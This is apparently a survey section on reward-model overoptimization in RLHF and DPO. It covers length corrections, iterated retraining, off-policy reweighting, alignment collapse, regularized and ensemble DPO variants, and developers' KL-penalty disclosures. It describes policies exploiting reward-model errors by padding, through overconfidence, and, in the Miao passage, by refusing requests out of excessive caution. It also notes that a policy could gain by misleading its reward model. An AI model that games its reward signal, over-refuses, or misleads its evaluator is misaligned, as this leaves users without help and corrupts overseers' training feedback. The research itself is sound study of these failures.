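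The theorem rules out certainty but still allows for useful evidence, such as the correlations Wen and colleagues found. The definition of a shift is also strict, since even the smallest change in the average of another unwanted feature counts.

An experiment meant to show substitution in practice used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each setting was run with four random seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA requires free-form answers.

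| Penalty per 100 tokens | Length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The stronger penalty clearly did harm, because without it both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The evidence that optimization pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these responses, or whether the policy refused more often. Sycophancy, the other feature they tracked, didn't change significantly. The experiment also used a fixed penalty during reinforcement learning, not a retrained reward model such as ODIN.

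Their second experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each used to choose the best of 64 responses. One correction fits a curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracts it. This reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares. Quality improved for two reward models, fell for two and barely changed for the fifth. The other correction removes the direction in the reward model's features that separates long from short responses to the same prompt. It improved quality for four of the five models, so some corrections still work under optimization.

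Miao and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern when they tested a length penalty as a baseline for EPPO. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policy's remaining exploit was to refuse requests out of excessive caution. They did not measure whether the penalty had increased those refusals.

### Testing a correction under optimization

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the survey's own tests. Twelve, including ODIN and RRM, improved the trained policy, but their papers did not report what happened to a full set of other unwanted features. The papers on the remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the surveyed papers measured the policy's expressed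 confidence.

The proposed test compares a policy optimized against the original reward model with one optimized against the corrected model. Best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run is enough optimization for the test. A judge independent of the reward model measures the change in quality, and the developer also reports changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the outcome can depend on the reference policy, the test should use at least two reference policies from different model families.

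Developers should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Shrinking every score has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty, which could by itself explain an apparent improvement. If quality falls, developers can try applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction helps, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, the correction probably removed information about real quality, since longer answers are sometimes better.

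A correction that passes its tests could still have shifted the bias to a feature nobody measured. Measuring a broader set of features makes this less likely, but the developer has to choose them before knowing what the policy will exploit.

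## Retraining the reward model on fresh samples

In iterated or online RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. Developers don't need to predict which errors the policy will exploit, because this method corrects them afterwards, whereas adversarial training searches for them in advance.

### The loop and its costs

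Each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask people which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model, usually on the old and new comparisons together.
4. Optimize the policy against the new reward model.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described an early version of this method in 2022. Roughly once a week, the company gave crowdworkers its latest models to compare, added the results to its existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. The new comparisons included many more high-quality responses, so the reward models could learn finer distinctions among them. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained only on the original data. Repeated rounds of retraining are now normal in production, according to the survey *Deep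 Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Fresh comparisons address distribution shift directly. Suppose the initial policy gave one kind of overrated response once in 10,000 times, and the current policy gives it half the time. A set of 1,000 pairs from the initial policy would probably contain no such response, while about 500 of 1,000 pairs from the current policy would compare one such response with a different kind. Collecting a new dataset from the current policy returns the coverage coefficient C in the earlier error bound, ε√C(π), to 1, though C rises again as training continues.

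The main drawback is that every round requires new human labels, which take time and money to collect. Developers can avoid some of this labeling by reusing old comparisons. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta started Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

### A prediction from fitted curves

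Gao and colleagues used their scaling law for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose training covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same law, it gains (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)). The total is then

R_k(d) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single run gains about 5.4 units of gold reward, and five rounds gain about 8.6. Going from one round to two adds 1.4 units, but going from four to five adds only 0.4.

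This prediction comes from curves fitted to single runs, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. They could change, since pooling the data should improve later reward models and a better policy has less left to gain. The prediction also assumes that distances add up, as they would if every round moved the policy in the same direction. Five perpendicular steps of length 2 would take the policy only about 4.5 units from its starting point, rather than 10.

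The formula must also fail when k is large. It predicts a gain of 19 units for 1,000 rounds, because the fitted law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it overestimates the gain from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to hold only up to some maximum k, which they did not determine. Even within that range, retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from selecting on noise.

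### Four rounds against a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and most of the reward models had 70 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

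They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Using everything worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only, an ensemble of all rounds' models, or their averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a point in between | Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most robust |

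In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept positive scores even at high divergence, whichever data the reward model trained on. Pooling all the data gave the highest scores, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

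Some of this improvement came from fresher data rather than more data, since reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. The further gain from pooling is harder to interpret because the pooled dataset had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the last round, and Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so quantity could matter a great deal at this scale.

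When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from weights between the previous round's start and end, much as WARP does, improved results steadily but could not recover the most damaged runs. With 160-million-parameter reward models, this intermediate start worked better, and ensembles did nearly as well as pooling the data.

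The levelling-off fits the prediction that later rounds add less, but the experiment doesn't test the formula for R_k, which assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped. The best policies here restarted every round. The rounds were also far longer than in the worked example, where each covers a distance of 2 (4 nats). Splitting a run into rounds can't help much if the policy has already collapsed by the end of the first. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy should therefore stop each round early.

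Restarting the policy and pooling the data both require more compute. Over four rounds, a pooled reward model processes 10,000 comparisons per pass instead of 4,000. Even with these small models, one four-round run took about 35 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A cheaper approach is to reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each pair's loss by

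w = [ π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π_ref(y⁺ | x) · π_ref(y⁻ | x) ],

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to give each response, the pair counts nine times as much. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy, provided that the labels follow the same preferences.

The correction matters when the reward model can't fit people's preferences everywhere. Ordinary training then gives the best fit for the initial policy's responses, even with unlimited data, while the weighted loss favours accuracy on the current policy's responses. But weighting adds no information about responses missing from the data, so it can't correct an exploit that appears in none of the comparisons.

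The weights also vary enormously for long responses, which makes the estimate noisy. Ackermann and colleagues reduced this noise mainly by raising the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so all but the most extreme weights end up close to 1.

They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. The table shows win rates against the datasets' reference responses, measured with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The "synthetic labels" method samples new responses from the current policy but labels them automatically.

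| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Synthetic labels | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The full method beat standard RLHF in every setting, but much of the gain probably came from moving the reference. In a separate test with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two is uncertain. The same group's later reset experiments, described above, also produced a large gain for Pythia 1B on this task without changing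 the reward model.

### Using the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every policy update without new human labels. The reward model receives the policy's last-layer hidden states along with the text. An attention layer extracts information from these states and mixes it with the reward model's own features, giving the extracted information more weight as training goes on. Only the attention layer and the final scoring layer change, so each update takes little compute.

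The labels come from the reward model itself. In each group of responses to a prompt, the highest-scoring one counts as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The loss combines the usual Bradley–Terry term with a term that minimizes the entropy of the group's standardized scores, which favours groups where one response scores well above the rest.

The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates.

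| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retraining only the scoring layer | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states without retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment, so the labels it generated must have been correct often enough to help on ordinary responses.

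R2M's preference labels are less trustworthy once the policy finds an exploit. If a bad response gets the highest score in its group, R2M labels it as preferred and trains the reward model to score it even higher. The hidden states might help the reward model recognize such a response, but the labels would not mark it as bad. Huang and colleagues found that R2M policies reached higher rewards and higher KL divergence than ordinary policies. The higher rewards are weak evidence of quality because the reward model changed too.

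### How retraining can entrench an error

Retraining may converge to a bad reward model even when the labels are correct. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on responses from the policy optimized against it would leave it unchanged. A stable reward model is accurate on the policy's responses, but there may be better responses that the policy never produces.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, prove in a simple model that retraining can leave the direction of the reward model's weight vector w unchanged. A response is a vector of features y, and the policy maximizes the reward model's score, w · y, minus a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖². The best response is then y = w/β. Retraining on that response by gradient descent changes w by a multiple of y, which is parallel to w, so only the length of w changes.

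For example, suppose the reward model starts with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on padding, which has no value, and every response from the policy has half as much padding as helpfulness. Feedback on these responses can scale both weights up or down together, but it can't show that only helpfulness matters, so the ratio of the weights stays at 2:1. If the policy varied the two features independently, feedback could show that padding has no value.

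Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for the broader feedback loop in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and thereby shapes its next training set. They trace it to a missing term in the policy's objective. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. If the policy instead took account of retraining, its effective reward would be

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

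Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when this response is given slightly more weight in the training data, and g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to those parameters. The second term therefore measures how training on this response changes the average score across all the policy's responses.

They argue that this term discourages exploitation, because retraining on an overrated response lowers its score. But the objective is still the learned reward, not the true one. The term also favours a response if retraining the reward model on it would raise the scores of the policy's other responses, whether or not the increase is warranted. A policy that optimized the exact term could therefore benefit from misleading the reward model.

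Their practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), avoids much of this problem by considering only a response's effect on its own score. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction is proportional to

−( r(x, y) − U(x, y) ) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where U is the true reward and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. This lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Since U is normally unknown, a "lookahead" version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, the method assumes that the response is still overrated and lowers its reward further.

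In a simulation with ten-dimensional responses, a standard policy approached the true optimum and then drifted away, while FPO with access to U converged to it. Two simpler changes each largely eliminated the drift: enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each, and training it on the full history instead of the latest 50 samples. Training on the latest 500 samples did not reliably help.

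The language model experiment gives weaker support. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations, each time on the best of eight short responses. They then used another language model to compare the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
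| Lookahead FPO vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first comparison favours FPO because it used the true preferences to choose among the eight responses, while standard training had only the reward model's scores. Unusually, those "true" preferences came from the frozen starting model, which rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text. This version of FPO may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The lookahead version chose responses without access to the true preferences, and its lead was small (one-sided p = 0.03). Each policy came from a single training run, so the test doesn't account for variation between runs.

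### When fresh comparisons correct an error

New comparisons can correct a reward model's error only if they contain evidence against it. For example, a pair of responses gives direct evidence about padding only if one is more padded than the other. If the policy pads a share p of its responses, independently within each pair, the share of informative pairs is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 50%, but only about 2% when p is 99%. A developer who waits until nearly every response uses an exploit may therefore collect very little evidence about it.

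Comparing new responses with older ones solves this problem. If the initial policy pads 1% of its responses and the current one pads 99%, about 98% of pairs with one response from each policy contain exactly one padded response. Anthropic likewise deployed snapshots from different stages of training at the same time. Old comparisons should also be kept after the policy stops padding. Its new responses then provide no evidence that padding is bad, so a reward model trained only on the newest data could stop penalizing padding, and the policy could start doing it again.

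Retraining on fresh samples does not help if the labels are wrong. If people tend to choose padded answers because they look more thorough, each round of labeling repeats the error and further optimization produces more padding. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this failure because they used the same gold reward model to label the comparisons and judge the policies. Detecting it requires more reliable judgments than the ones used as labels, such as those from evaluators who check facts or spend more time on each comparison.

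## Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO and other direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimize. The policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), gives little information about responses outside those pairs. Because the same network defines both the policy and its implicit reward, any error in the reward is also an error in the policy.

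### How probability moves outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Training can raise this ratio by making the preferred response more likely, or by making both responses less likely but reducing the probability of the rejected one by a larger factor. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The table shows the reference policy and two other policies, with β = 0.1.

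| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Favours A | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Favours C | 9% | 0.01% | 90.99% | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it gives A and B less often than before and nearly always gives C, the worst response. The loss doesn't penalize this because C appears in no comparison.

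Changing β doesn't solve the problem. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze a policy that can set each response's probability separately, trained on pairs that share no responses. For every β, the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, even if the preferred responses keep only a tiny probability. Changing β only affects how quickly training approaches that minimum.

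*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that even contradictory labels don't prevent a policy from shifting probability to responses outside the preference data. Suppose responses A and B start out equally likely, and one label prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest when A and B remain equally likely, however small their probabilities are. A policy that gives each of them 50% of the time has the same loss as one that gives each 0.1% of the time and a third response, C, the other 99.8%.

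Fisch and colleagues also show how gradient descent can reach such policies, using a simple model that chooses each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary has five equally likely words, and "the cat sat quietly" is labeled as better than "the cat sat loudly". The sentences differ in one word, so training only raises the logit of "quietly" and lowers that of "loudly". Once each logit has changed by 3, the preferred sentence's probability has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%, while that of "quietly quietly quietly quietly" has risen to 57%. Real language models use context, but training them on pairs of similar responses carries the same risk.

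### Overoptimization curves for three algorithms

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two other direct alignment algorithms, IPO and SLiC. If z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, their losses are:

| Algorithm | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) |
| IPO | (z − 1)² |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) |

DPO's loss keeps falling as z grows. SLiC's stops falling at z = 1, and IPO's rises again beyond that point.

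"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on TL;DR summarization, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β to produce different KL divergences from the reference policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at a given β and overoptimized less, though only the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

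The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fit about as well, so the results aren't evidence for one law over the other.

With weak KL constraints, most runs reached their highest win rate after 25% of the first pass over the data, so win rates could decline without repeated training on the same pairs.

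The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference, but they kept the reward model fixed, whereas in a direct alignment algorithm, enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model.

Penalizing length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model and may have made it worse. The penalty improved the length-corrected win rate, but over part of the KL range the policy did worse than one trained with standard DPO. The policy therefore exploited other features besides length.

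For a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were poor guides to when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, likewise found that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

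A drop in the probability of the preferred responses isn't a reliable warning of overoptimization either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on preferred responses, so those responses tend to become less likely whenever the policy moves away from the reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates first improved as this probability fell, and declined only later.

### Adding a supervised loss

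One remedy is to add a supervised loss that keeps the preferred responses likely. Liu and colleagues derive this loss from a pessimistic objective, in which the policy maximizes its reward under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons:

max over π of min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

Here L(r) is the usual reward-model loss, η sets the degree of pessimism, and E_base[r] is the average reward of a set of baseline responses.

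They turn this into a practical loss in three steps:

1. They exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a fixed reward function.
2. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), and its KL-penalized reward is β log Z(x).
3. They express the reward through that policy, as in DPO. Z(x) cancels, which leaves, apart from a constant,

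L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) − ηβ · E_base[ log π(y | x) ].

They use the preferred responses as the baseline, so the second term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. In the three-response example, any positive weight on this term makes the combined loss lowest when the policy always gives A. Changing β in DPO only rescales each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term also changes its direction.

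Liu and colleagues tested this method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), on two models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points because only 150 prompts were used per model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO raised length-corrected win rates from 21.2% to 23.3% and from 15.4% to 15.5%. RPO also kept the probability of preferred responses higher during training, but this is weak evidence of less overoptimization because the added term trains the policy to do that.

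The derivation also has a gap where it exchanges the maximum and minimum. This step is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues, who introduced χPO, prove that the method can fail without this condition.

Their counterexample uses one prompt and the same four responses as their earlier argument against the KL penalty. One is a safe response with a reward of 0.5, and two are rare responses that the comparisons may miss. There are now two candidate reward functions: r₁ gives the first rare response a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and r₂ does the reverse.

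When neither rare response appears in the data, r₁ and r₂ fit it equally well and lead to the same supervised loss, which the proof computes on the reference policy's responses. The method may therefore choose r₂ when r₁ is correct. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the resulting policy gives a worthless response to this prompt at least about half the time.

With a larger β, the policy loses reward on a second prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others. The policy's shortfall with n comparisons is then at least 0.043/log n, and lowering this bound to 0.001 would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ comparisons.

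If the average of r₁ and r₂ were also a candidate, the method would choose it. Neither rare response has a higher reward than the safe one under that average, so at a small β the policy would nearly always give the safe response. The reward functions that a fixed neural network architecture can represent don't generally form a convex set, but there are far more than two of them. The proof therefore doesn't establish how often this failure occurs in practice.

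### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model but keep DPO's simple offline training. They train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's:

L_distill(π) = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log( π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) ) + β log( π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )² ].

If the reward model scores y₁ two points above y₂ and β = 1, the loss is zero when training has multiplied the odds of y₁ over y₂ by e², or about 7.4. Increasing the odds further raises this loss, whereas it would continue to lower the DPO loss. IPO is the special case in which the target gap is 1 for every pair.

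The pairs need no human labels, and the reward model can score them all before training starts. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

If the pairs cover every possible response, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as KL-penalized reinforcement learning on the same reward model. Distillation therefore prevents unlimited implicit rewards, but the policy can still learn the reward model's errors. If coverage is incomplete, probability can also move to responses outside the data. In the three-response example, a policy trained only on A and B could match the target gap exactly and still give C 90% of the time.

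To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version with several reward models, r₁ to r_k. The ideal policy would have the highest KL-penalized advantage over the reference policy under whichever reward model rates it worst. In practice, they minimize

min over i of L_distill(r_i, π) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first term lets the policy match whichever reward model it already fits best, so the pessimism has to come from the second term, a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. Minimizing this divergence is equivalent to minimizing a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses.

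This shortcut has the same weakness as RPO. With only r₁ and r₂ from the counterexample above, it would choose the policy for one of them, which favours a rare response, while the ideal pessimistic policy would favour the safe response.

Fisch and colleagues tested both versions on TL;DR data with an artificial length bias. They relabeled the comparisons with an oracle reward model, which preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs with a clear difference in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, with the longer summary preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. For the pessimistic version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

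| Share of pairs preferring the longer summary | Result, judged by the oracle |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | All distillation methods beat DPO and IPO; the five-model version was generally best |
| Above 60% | Distilling a single reward model was best |

When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. This probably explains the ensemble's success, but building the ensemble required the researchers to know which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run did not improve results. Adding the reversed KL penalty to DPO without distillation did worse than the distillation methods.

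Without an artificial bias, the benefit was small. In comparisons judged by a Gemini model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

### An ensemble of DPO policies

Barla and colleagues apply pessimism without a reward model. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small adapters on a shared model. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response:

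π_out(y | x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y | x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

where ζ_ℓ(x) puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale.

As an example, ignore ζ and suppose that two policies give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Second policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Minimum | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Combined policy | 77% | 15% | 8% |

C becomes rare because only one policy favours it. If both policies favoured C, combining them would not help.

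Summing the minimums over all possible texts is infeasible, but the algorithm can still sample from the combined policy. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. If it drew from the first policy in the table, it would accept 65% of draws. The more the policies disagree, the fewer draws it accepts and the longer sampling takes.

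With high probability, PEPO's shortfall in KL-penalized reward against a target policy is at most about

√( C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N ),

ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R. Here N is the number of comparisons, R is the reward range, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. C measures how well the data cover the target policy. Unlike the guarantees for χPO and RPO, this one doesn't require knowing the distribution that produced the responses, which developers often lack when the responses come from other companies' models.

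The guarantee treats every prompt and response separately, so it is of little use for text. Even with one prompt and 1,000 possible responses, |A|² is one million, and the theorem requires an ensemble of 59 policies at 95% confidence. The experiments used far fewer policies, and the main experiments combined them token by token instead of using the exact sampling method.

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and then stayed stable, with three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. These are the win rates at each method's best checkpoint:

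| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts. The reported results with a 34-billion-parameter model are also good. Larger ensembles did worse on the two 7-billion-parameter models, probably because each policy had less data.

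PEPO's main drawback is that it doesn't produce a single trained model. Generating a response requires running every adapter, and developers can't easily continue training the combined policy.

### What online training changes

Online variants of DPO collect new comparisons, as iterated RLHF does, but train the policy on them directly. In the three-response example, the policy that favours C would produce a pair containing A and C about 16% of the time. Training on a correct label for that pair would then raise the probability of A relative to C.

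As with retrained reward models, new comparisons provide no information about good responses that the policy never samples. Fully online methods can do without a dataset with good coverage, but Huang and colleagues note that they must explore actively instead.

In offline training, RPO adds the supervised term to keep the policy close to familiar responses. Huang and colleagues describe an online method by Xie and colleagues that reverses the term's sign to encourage the policy to try less familiar ones. That method has guarantees for general policy classes without the convexity condition, because new feedback can correct its optimistic estimates.

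## Evidence at large scale, and whether to improve the reward model or restrain the optimizer

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far on policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters, usually with a larger reward model or a language-model judge instead of human evaluators. These studies compare training with and without a safeguard. Companies that train much larger models disclose some of their safeguards but seldom publish such comparisons, so it is hard to tell which ones made a difference.

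### What the controlled studies cover

The table covers one study of each method. Resource requirements are relative to ordinary training with a single reward model, or to DPO for the two methods based on it.

| Method and study | Largest policy trained | Stand-in for true reward | Extra cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | 1.2B | 6B gold reward model | Running the reference policy on every response | The proxy reward can't show the right strength |
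| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | 1B | GPT-4o | Almost none | Weak when other models wrote the training responses |
| Choosing checkpoints (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 7B | Panel of three judges | Evaluating each checkpoint | Misses qualities that the rubric leaves out |
| Reference resets with GRPO (Ackermann and colleagues) | 3B | 8B gold reward model or GPT-4.1 nano | Longer training | Sometimes worse than a fixed reference |
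| Gradient regularization (Ackermann and colleagues) | 3B | GPT-4.1 nano or known math answers | A second gradient at each step | Worse than a KL penalty on TL;DR |
| Reward model ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | 1.4B | 7B gold reward model | Training and running every member | Errors that all members share |
| Bounded reward, PAR (Fu and colleagues) | 9B | Language-model judge | Scoring reference responses | Can't correct a wrong ranking |
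| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | 8B | Gold reward model in one setup | Three times the GPU-hours | Errors that both reward models share |
| Repeated retraining (Wolf and colleagues) | 410M | 7B gold reward model | New labels every round | Repeats errors in the labels |
| DPO ensemble, PEPO (Barla and colleagues) | 34B | AlpacaEval 2.0 judge | Running every policy to generate a response | Bad responses that all the policies favour |

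Only one of these studies went beyond 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger policies.

### What developers disclose about large training runs

Many developers no longer use a KL penalty when they train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a 355-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes reasoning training that uses GRPO without a KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), on a later version, says the developers removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement".

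The Allen Institute for AI made a similar change. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its researchers tried KL coefficients from 0.03 to 0.1 for OLMo 2, and chose 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues list the institute's next model, Olmo 3, among those trained without a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version moved gradually away from its reference policy as its rewards rose.

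These choices don't show that the penalty was useless. *GLM-4.5* uses a smaller model to compare problem orders, response lengths and data sources for reasoning training, but it doesn't compare training with and without the KL penalty. Developers may also leave the penalty out for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

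Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses neither a KL penalty nor a fixed reference policy, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training. Its largest model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. But Moonshot did restrain each update of the earlier Kimi K2. The training loss was zero when

log( π(y | x)/π_old(y | x) ) = ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )/τ,

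where π_old is the policy that generated the response, r̄ is the average reward for the group and τ sets the strength. A larger τ makes each update smaller. Because π_old moves along with the policy, this works like resetting the reference at every iteration. It limits each step but not the total distance.

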